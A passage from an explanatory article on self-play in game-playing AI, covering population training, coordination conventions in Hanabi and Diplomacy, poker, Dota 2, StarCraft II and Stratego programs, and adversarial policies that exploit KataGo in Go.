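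The proof that long cycles exist uses contrived strategies. Each strategy has an identity number, which it encodes in its opening moves. Both players then look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern, including one huge cycle. In Go, stones placed on a player's own half of the board can encode about 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible person would play any of these strategies, and the proof doesn't show how often a learner would run into such a cycle.

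Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players for each game, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead and adding some programs that tried to lose. They found the mixture of players that formed an equilibrium, set those players aside as the top group, and repeated the process with the rest. A large group means a lot of cycling at that level. In all nine real games they tested, the middle groups were the largest, as expected. This was not the case in artificial games such as Colonel Blotto, in which players secretly divide a budget between battlefields.

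The samples are a weak point. Noughts and crosses alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, Go was tested on a 3×3 board, and the StarCraft players came from a learning system instead of the sampling procedure. Even among the strongest 3×3 Go strategies, some still beat one another in cycles.

If the spinning-top model is right, it helps to explain why AlphaZero could train against only its latest network. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search, or initial training on human games, starts a learner high up the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles to get caught in.

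### Training against a population

A learner that must cross the wide part needs more than one opponent. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general method called policy-space response oracles:

1. Start with a pool containing one policy, which plays at random.
2. Play the policies in the pool against one another, and record the average results in a table.
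3. Use the table to decide how often each policy should serve as an opponent.
4. Hold the pool fixed, and train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from it at those rates.
5. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 2.

The finished player is a weighted mixture of the pool, so it picks one policy at random before each game.

Several older methods differ only in step 3. If the newest policy gets all the weight, the learner goes round in circles as before. Equal weights give fictitious play, known as fictitious self-play when the replies come from reinforcement learning. Double oracle takes the weights from an equilibrium of the table. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with rock adds paper. The equilibrium of that two-policy table is to always play paper, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each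 a third of the time. No new policy can beat that, so training stops.

That example is also the worst case, because the pool had to include every move in the game. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many games need far fewer, but the table can still be very large. With n players and K policies per player, it has Kⁿ entries, so a four-player game with 20 policies per player needs 160,000. To save space, they built a version that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel and never stores the full table.

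Balduzzi and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in Colonel Blotto, with 10 coins and three battlefields, and in a smoother relative called differentiable Lotto. With the same amount of training, plain self-play did worst in both games. Weighting opponents equally worked about as well as using equilibrium weights, and the best results came from a new variant that trains each useful policy only against opponents it already beats or ties with. This helps keep the pool varied, because training rock to beat paper would make it more like scissors.

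Part of the benefit comes from just keeping old versions. When Balduzzi and colleagues pooled all the versions that self-play had produced, the pool slightly outperformed the methods that weighted opponents equally or by equilibrium in Blotto, though it came last in Lotto. However, they chose these games because they are highly cyclic, and saved versions didn't help in the Big 2 experiment.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested how large a pool has to be. They started with the weakest players in each sample and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest player that beat the pool on average. With small pools, training cycled through strategies without making lasting progress. Above a critical size, which varied from game to game, training reached the strongest players in almost all the real games. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar used an elaborate pool of this kind, with some members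 trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

Training against a population can also make a player better at some things than others. In Leduc poker, which uses only six cards, Lanctot and colleagues' methods won more from weak fixed opponents than neural fictitious self-play did, but were more exploitable. Which is better depends on whether the player will face weak opponents or someone searching for its flaws.

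### Private conventions

A learner can fail against an opponent that it did not face in training. In cooperative games, it can also fail because its strategy relies on its partner playing as a copy of itself would.

Lanctot and colleagues found that agents trained together in laser tag, where they score by hitting one another, did much worse with unfamiliar partners. They trained pairs of agents, then repeated the training with a different random seed. When they swapped partners between runs, the pair's combined score fell by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the hardest. It fell by only 0.3% in a game where agents gathered apples and could mostly ignore each other. Agents from the version with parallel levels lost 5.5% to 15% in laser tag.

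*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with a simpler game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. They earn 1 point if they both choose the same one of nine levers, and 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. Two copies trained together soon settle on one of the 1-point levers and score perfectly. Another pair will probably settle on a different one, so players from separate pairs will match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The best choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

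Their method, Other-Play, gets self-play to find this answer by scrambling labels that make no difference to the game:

π* = argmax over π of E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

J is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two partners' policies, and φ is a random relabelling, such as swapping the 1-point levers. A secret agreement to pull the third lever is now useless, since the partner's third lever may be a different one. Only conventions that still work after the relabelling improve the expected score.

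The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They spend a limited supply of hints, each about a colour or a number, to help one another play five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. The labels to scramble were the colours. For each method, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with different random seeds and network designs, then paired each one with itself and with the others:

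| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The second column shows that plain self-play produced agents that were nearly useless to one another, although the methods look almost identical in the first. In one pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Card prediction, an extra task in which agents learned to guess whether each card was playable, helped even more on its own than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

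Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The trial was small, and the players knew the game but weren't experts. The self-play agent had been scoring 20.99 with separately trained partners that differed only in their random seed, so working well with other programs didn't guarantee that it would work well with people.

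Other-Play only removes conventions that depend on symmetries somebody has listed in advance. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) goes further by having agents interpret a partner's past moves as if they carried no hidden message. In three-player Hanabi, its simplest agents scored 20.52 among themselves and 20.41 with separately trained partners, while Other-Play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. Giving up conventions lowered scores among themselves by about 3.5 points and raised scores with separately trained partners by about 3. With a bot that imitates human players, the difference was smaller, with Off-Belief Learning scoring 13.10 and Other-Play 12.18.

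Low regret does not protect against this. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 runs of a regret-based algorithm on a miniature version of Hanabi. The runs learned different conventions, and players from different runs failed when put together. The paper also gives conditions under which self-play holds up against unfamiliar players in multiplayer games. The main condition is that the game comes close to splitting into separate two-player zero-sum contests, which Hanabi is far from doing.

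### Diplomacy and the human anchor

Diplomacy combines both problems. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever holds 18 wins. All players write their orders at the same time. A unit usually needs support from another unit, often a rival's, to advance, and the support order must match the move exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they must guess one another's intentions from the moves.

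DORA, which had beaten top humans in the two-player version, also learned the seven-player game without human data. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, scored 11%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORAs from two separate training runs also did badly when each played among copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. Each run seems to have found its own workable way of playing, and agents trained differently did poorly among players who used it.

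Later, Bakhtin and colleagues entered DORA in a tournament with people. Its average score was 13%, which ranked it 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. That is close to an equal share, but far from the superhuman play of the two-player version.

Starting from human games helped, but the learner drifted away from human play as training went on. A method called piKL therefore keeps pulling it back. Each player maximises its expected score minus a penalty:

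u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here τ is the anchor, a policy trained to imitate people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when π equals τ and grows as π moves away from τ, and λ sets how strongly π is pulled toward τ. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy plays each action with probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected score.

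Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B scores 0.1 more. The policy plays B about 11% of the time with λ = 1, 23% with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01. It never plays a move that people never make, however good the move is, so the anchor can also rule out useful discoveries. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a Diplomacy program using λ = 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy and scored much higher against it.

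Bakhtin and colleagues then built this penalty into self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. Its planning models the players with a range of λ values, where higher values keep play closer to the human anchor and lower values put more weight on winning. Diplodocus itself plays with a low λ. The aim is to plan for roughly human behaviour from the other players without copying their mistakes.

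The tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games, each with one program and six people:

| Player | Rank by rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% |
| Best-rated human | 2 | 25% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% |
| Best reply to the imitation policy | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the values of λ used in training. Their scores have margins of error of about 4 points, so the results don't prove that either is better than the best humans or the simpler program in sixth place. The gap between them and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance.

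Cicero, the program Meta announced in 2022 to play full Diplomacy, used piKL as well. It also had to negotiate in English, so its anchor predicted what people would do based on both the board and the conversation so far. Self-play alone could hardly have taught it to negotiate with people because, as Bakhtin and colleagues note, agents that invent a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

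## What has self-play achieved beyond Go and chess?

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board. Poker, Dota 2, StarCraft II and Stratego hide some information from players, which undermines the kind of search that AlphaZero used. AlphaZero could evaluate a position without considering how the players would have acted in other positions. In poker, the value of a bet depends on which other hands the player would also have bet, because opponents soon learn to fold against someone who bets only with strong cards. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), a researcher on a Stratego program explains that the more a player bluffs, the more the opponent expects it and the less each bluff is worth.

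### Poker: hidden cards

The standard method for poker is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. It applies regret matching separately at every information set, meaning everything a player can see at one decision, such as "I hold a queen and my opponent has just bet". It works like this:

1. For each information set, keep a running total of regret for each action, starting at zero.
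2. Choose actions in proportion to their positive totals. If no total is positive, choose among them equally.
3. Play the current strategies against each other through every possible deal, and work out what each action would have earned on average.
4. Add to each action's total the difference between what it would have earned and what the current mix earned.
5. Repeat many times, and use the average of all the strategies along the way.

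Step 4 is the following update:

R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + Σ w(h) · [v(h, a) − v(h)], summing over all h in I

I is the information set, and each h is one of the situations the player might be in, such as facing a king. The player earns v(h, a) on average by taking action a there, and v(h) by following its current strategy. The weight w(h) is the chance that the cards and the opponent's moves lead to h, assuming the player does everything it can to get there. Without this "counterfactual" assumption, the program would stop learning about situations that its current strategy avoids.

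A simple poker game uses three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card, and player 1 may then bet another chip. If player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, folding loses one chip, while calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king.

In 12 average deals, player 2 holds the queen four times, twice against the jack and twice against the king. Suppose that player 1 bets every king and half the jacks, so player 2 faces three bets. Folding every time would lose 3 chips, and calling every time would lose 2. Player 2 starts by calling half the time and folding half the time, which loses 2.5. In the next round, suppose player 1 has stopped bluffing and bets only the two kings.

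| Round | Player 2 calls | If always folding | If always calling | Current mix | Total regret, fold | Total regret, call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −3 | −2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −4 | −4 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 25% | | | | | |

After round 1, only calling has a positive total, so player 2 always calls. That goes badly in round 2, which leaves totals of 1.5 for folding and 0.5 for calling, so player 2 then folds 75% of the time and calls 25%. At equilibrium, player 2 calls with the queen a third of the time. Bluffing would be unprofitable if player 2 called more often, and worth doing every time if player 2 called less often. CFR's average strategy approaches this balance even though the program has no built-in concept of bluffing.

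Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that keeping regret low in every information set also keeps it low for the game as a whole. In two-player poker, CFR's low regret is therefore guaranteed to lead to equilibrium, but CFR has to store totals for every information set. With compression, researchers have managed this for games with up to 10¹⁴ information sets, while no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have, has about 10¹⁶⁴ states.

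Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, got around this by first solving a smaller game, which treated similar hands as the same hand and allowed only certain bet sizes. Self-play with a version of CFR produced a rough strategy for the whole game. During a match, Libratus recalculated the later part of each hand in finer detail. Overnight, it added responses to the bet sizes that were missing from its rough strategy and that its opponents had used most, so the professionals found fewer of these gaps as the match went on.

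In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading professionals. It beat all four and won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands overall, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, played six-player poker, where low regret no longer guarantees an equilibrium. It learned a rough strategy by self-play in eight days on one 64-core server. Searching ahead to the end of a hand would have taken too much computation, so its search stopped earlier and allowed each player four ways to continue: the rough strategy, or one of three variants that fold, call or raise more often. A plan that works only if everyone else sticks to one known strategy would do badly in such a search.

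Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. The standard error was 2.5, so its lead is less certain than Libratus's.

### Dota 2: long games and teamwork

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one hero and sees only the parts of the map near their team's units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game and 150 in Go. At each decision it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

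A win or loss after 20,000 decisions gives little information about any one of them, so OpenAI's researchers added rewards for events along the way, such as collecting resources or a character dying. They chose these rewards at the start from their own knowledge of the game and found them important for successful training. To keep the game zero-sum, they subtracted each team's reward from the other's.

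Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. To encourage teamwork, the designers mixed each hero's own reward with the team's average. If one hero earned 10 points and the others none, full sharing would give each hero 2. Sharing less early in training made it easier for the network to learn which hero's actions had helped.

The learning method was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. It maximises the average of:

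min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The advantage, A, is how much better the action did than the value function predicted. ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose a good action had a probability of 10% and ε is 0.2. Raising that probability past 12% in that update brings no further gain, which prevents a few lucky games from changing the policy too much.

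OpenAI Five played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the other 20%, which made it less likely to forget how to beat the older ones. The designers also varied the heroes and items at random so that training covered more of the situations human opponents might create.

Training took 180 days over ten months. It used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or roughly 7 × 10²² operations, and OpenAI estimated that it covered about 45,000 years of play. It also needed regular human attention, with researchers changing the game version, the inputs or the network more than 20 times. They used a procedure they called "surgery" to carry over what the old network had learned. They made one change eight days before their most important match.

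On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units. Hand-written scripts also controlled some choices, such as the order in which heroes bought items.

Two games were too few to show how the program would cope with unusual tactics, so OpenAI then let the public play it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that people abandoned. It also won about 99% of the finished games, which is still remarkable, but 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times, some of them more than once.

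### StarCraft II: many viable strategies

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy their opponent's buildings, again with most of the map hidden. A fast attack can beat a player who spends early on growth, a good defence can beat the fast attack, and growth can beat a player who spends too much on defence. A learner that trained only against its latest version could therefore keep cycling through these strategies without getting better overall.

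DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached its final form in 2019, dealt with this by training a league of programs at the same time. Perolat and colleagues describe the method as inspired by policy-space response oracles, which train new players against mixtures of old ones. AlphaStar's league had members with different jobs:

- **Main agents** were meant to become good all-round players. They trained against one another and against past members of the league, with more games against those that they found hardest to beat.
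- **Main exploiters** trained only to beat the current main agents, and did not need to be good against anyone else.
- **League exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

When an exploiter succeeded or ran out of time, the league kept a frozen copy of it as a future opponent. A main exploiter then started again from a network trained on human games and looked for another weakness. The league trained three main agents, one for each of the game's races, alongside three main exploiters and six league exploiters. After 44 days of training, it held almost 900 players.

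AlphaStar also relied heavily on human games. Its first network learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, which already made it better than about 84% of human players. During self-play, DeepMind penalised it for moving too far from human play, and sometimes rewarded it for following the opening plan of a human game. Random exploration is unlikely to find a plan that takes hundreds of correct actions to work. In DeepMind's tests, versions trained without human data were much weaker.

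AlphaStar played ranked StarCraft II games online anonymously. It reached Grandmaster level with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. That put it among the best players in the world, although it did not show that it could reliably beat the very best. OpenAI Five had the more impressive match result, but AlphaStar played the full game with fewer restrictions.

### Stratego: vast hidden information

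Stratego has a smaller board and much slower play, but hides far more information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, most of which have ranks, and tries to capture the other's flag. The opponent learns a piece's rank only when it attacks or is attacked. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 10³³ possible arrangements for one player, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. The best poker programs keep track of all the hands an opponent might hold, which is impossible for 10³³ arrangements. DeepMind (2022) notes that the length of the game adds to the difficulty, because players often make hundreds of moves before one wins.

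DeepMind's DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues presented in 2022, did no search during training. Instead, it changed the reward to stop self-play from going round in circles:

1. Choose a reference policy. Whenever a player takes an action more often than the reference does, charge it a penalty and pay the same amount to its opponent.
2. Train both players on the changed game until their strategies settle down.
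3. Make the resulting policy the new reference, and repeat.

For an action a, the penalty is η · log(π(a) / π_ref(a)), where π(a) and π_ref(a) are the probabilities that the player and the reference give to that action. A larger η makes learning more stable but keeps the result closer to the reference.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. They start with a reference that chooses heads 99.9% of the time, and set η to 0.2. The first round of training settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. Applying the same formula again gives about 47% and 39% in the second round, and 48% and 50% in the third. Moving the reference after each round gradually removes the bias that a single fixed reference would have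 left in both players.

In Stratego, however, DeepNash still gave small probabilities to terrible moves. Since a game can last up to 2,000 moves, a patient opponent could wait for one. DeepNash's designers trained it to drop the least likely actions and added hand-written rules for use in matches. One rule used a two-move look-ahead to remove moves that looked like obvious mistakes, and another helped the program keep track of what a piece's earlier moves had shown. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, helped find such weaknesses.

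The look-ahead and memory rules seemed to prevent mistakes that DeepNash had made against people, but they did not significantly improve its results against a copy of itself without the rules. Self-play alone had not shown that these mistakes mattered, probably because DeepNash's copies rarely exploited them.

In April 2022, the Stratego program DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on Gravon, an online games site, and ranked third there. It also won at least 97% of its games against eight older programs. Sokota and colleagues argue that the Gravon result overstates DeepNash's level, because most of the strongest human players had already left the site. The opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, losing to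 most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

The same group's program, Ataraxos, has a much stronger record. According to an October 2026 Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), it trained on 163 million games against itself. It won 15 games, lost one and drew four against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

Twenty games is a small sample, but the conditions favoured Niemeijer. The games were spread over three weeks, he knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. It surprised people by putting strong pieces near the front more often than human players do, and by making some bluffs that they considered far too risky.

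Ataraxos trains with penalties similar to DeepNash's, but changes their strength over time. It starts with large updates and a strong pull towards random play, then reduces both. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the pull too quickly made the program improve fast at first, but its play lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. Reducing it too slowly left the program weaker than it could have been.

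Ataraxos also looks ahead during a match, whereas DeepNash did so only in the narrow rule for removing mistakes. A second network, trained on the finished program's self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses it to create plausible versions of the board. It tries its possible moves on these boards, has the main network play both sides for up to 40 moves, and averages the estimated results. It then adjusts its policy towards the better moves for that decision only.

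Sokota and colleagues tested what each part of the search added:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Main network alone | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search that guesses hidden pieces without the trained network | 2148 |
| Search without the penalty for departing from the main network | 1733 |

The full search adds 123 points, enough to win about two-thirds of the points against the network alone. Guessing the pieces well seems to account for more than half of the gain, although the margins of error overlap. In the last row, where the search could move freely away from the main network, the program played much worse. The search was optimising against the network as a model of the opponent, and it found moves that worked only against the network's own habits.

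The search may not have been necessary to beat top players. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the main network alone won 50-game series against three of the world's top four players. With search, it beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, by a larger margin than before.

The same approach gave record scores in the cooperative card game Hanabi, averaging 24.65 out of 25 in two-player games, but only when agents played with copies of themselves. It also beat the best existing programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

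Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 in computing. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, 34 times as many as Ataraxos, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. A fast simulator explains part of the difference, but Ataraxos also learned more from each game.

### How much human knowledge went in?

One more program helps test whether all these additions are necessary. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for Generals.io, a simple strategy game in which players build armies on a partly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. The agent used PPO and always trained against its latest version, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It had no league and no human games to learn from. After seven days of training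 on four graphics processors, it beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

The designers still had to make the game easier at first, because two players acting at random almost never capture a base on a full-size map, which left the program nothing to learn from. They started with the bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart whenever the program could win at least 60% of its games against a random opponent.

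For matches, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's weights over roughly its last 1,000 updates. From the 4,000th update on, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every check, by an average of 65 Elo points. They suggest that the averaged network may retain the ability to play against opponents that the latest version no longer meets.

The table compares the seven programs. Their training figures use different units, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

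| Program | Human games used in training | Reward | Other human help | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | None | Chips won | Simplified hands and bets; learned which bets its opponents used | Millions of processor-core hours |
| Pluribus | None | Chips won | Simplified hands and bets | 8 days on one server |
| OpenAI Five | None | Winning, plus hand-chosen events | Scripts for buying items; restricted game | About 45,000 years of play |
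| AlphaStar | 971,000 | Winning, plus following human opening plans | Roles for league members | 44 days with 12 learners |
| DeepNash | None | Winning, with a changing penalty | Rules against common mistakes; a champion's advice | 5.5 billion games |
| Ataraxos | None | Winning, with a shrinking penalty | Separate networks for arranging and moving pieces | 163 million games |
| Generals.io agent | None | Winning | Bases that start close together | 7 days on 4 graphics processors |

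The claim of "no human knowledge" is true of every program here except AlphaStar if it means that no records of human games were used. But people put a good deal of knowledge into the rest of the design. They simplified poker, decided which events in Dota 2 deserved a reward, and wrote rules to prevent mistakes that DeepNash had not learned to avoid. They also chose what information each network received. For example, once the Generals.io program had seen the enemy base, it was given a map with the base marked, so it didn't have to learn to remember where the base was.

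Some of this help mainly saves computing. An earlier Generals.io program had used extra rewards because without them it learned to attack too aggressively and became easy to exploit. Straka and colleagues tried similar rewards in a separate experiment. Programs with the extra rewards led those without them by 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but by only 90 after 48 hours. They expect the lead to shrink further with more training. This suggests that more training can sometimes replace hand-chosen rewards, though it doesn't prove that it would in a game as complicated as Dota 2 or StarCraft II.

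Data from human games is harder to replace with self-play when a program has to cooperate with people, as Cicero did in Diplomacy. The games in the table are all competitive, and a program can win them without playing as people do.

All seven programs also needed a simulator that follows the rules of the game. For Dota 2, this was the game itself, whose rules take hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Straka and colleagues wrote their own simulator and replayed 10,000 real games in it, and every square of the board matched on every turn. Sokota and colleagues think their method could help with many other strategic problems if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Building one is easier for a board game than for robot soccer or a business negotiation.

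## How can a superhuman self-taught player lose to a weak one?

Go has an exact simulator and a clear winner, so a serious weakness in a self-taught Go player must come from the situations that came up in training or from what the network learned from them, not from the simulator or the reward. Researchers found weaknesses of this kind in simulated robots before they found them in Go.

### Winning by falling over

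In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked players that another group had trained by self-play in a physics simulator. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker, also humanoid, tries to stop it. In other games, the humanoids take penalty kicks or wrestle in a ring. All the players had trained for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, so they had faced some variety of play.

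Gleave and colleagues froze one player, the victim, and trained a new opponent, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat it. Because the victim no longer changed, training the opponent was an ordinary one-player learning problem. The opponent trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim.

The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet it won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. To test whether it was physically getting in the way, Gleave and colleagues hid its position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning because of what the runner observed. Hiding the normal blocker's position made the runner worse, as expected, and it lost 78% of its games instead of 47%.

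Odd behaviour alone was not enough to win in You Shall Not Pass or wrestling, where opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games, although they did much better in the penalty shootout. The attack also did not work against every victim. A wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. The attack was also less effective when the wrestlers were four-legged "ants", whose bodies give an opponent fewer numbers to observe.

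Training the victim further against the adversary protected it from that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that beat the retrained victim, this time by physically interfering with it. They thought repeating this process might eventually protect against a range of adversaries.

These robots were not especially good at their games, however, and a much stronger player might have had no such weaknesses.

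### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). It learns by a more efficient version of the AlphaZero loop. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than the best human players when it runs 4,096 search simulations, called visits, before each move.

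Their attack combined the frozen victim with AlphaZero's search:

1. Freeze KataGo. The adversary may run KataGo's network on any position, but has no access to its weights.
2. Start the adversary's network from random weights and have it play KataGo. Train it only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When the adversary searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Ordinary self-play would use the adversary's own network for both sides.
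4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary wins often enough, move to a later version or give KataGo more search.

The first adversary won because KataGo passed too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, an area doesn't count as a player's territory while enemy stones remain in it. The adversary left some stones in KataGo's area, and KataGo passed without removing them. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

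They repeated the attack on this version and found a more serious weakness. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but for most of the game its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

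This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. An equilibrium player that alternated colours would lose at most half its games on average, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It also gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits, which suggests it wasn't winning by planning further ahead.

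Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This cycle fits poorly with Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture, in which cycles become rarer as players get stronger. However, their way of sampling players was unlikely to produce an opponent specialised in beating one program.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

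A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that if someone trained a program to beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times, it would be doubtful who had really won. Discovering KataGo's weakness did take a lot of computing, about 14% as much as KataGo's own training. But a person could then exploit the weakness without any computing, which partly answers the objection.

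### Three attempts at a defence

A person can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid the ring, so we might expect a superhuman program to learn it quickly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to defend against the trick by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the trick was already under way. They later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. The version from December 2023 never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. It still used a slight variation of the same trick.

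Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no benefit, then could not recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier board positions. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each new KataGo could usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, so it wasn't forgetting old defences as it learned new ones. But the ninth adversary could still beat the final KataGo. They then trained a separate adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of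 the computing used to train KataGo.

A Go program with a different architecture was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks. KataGo used a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, in which each layer can combine information from anywhere on the board. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. It lost to a retrained cyclic adversary, and it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

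| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 1 million | 82% |
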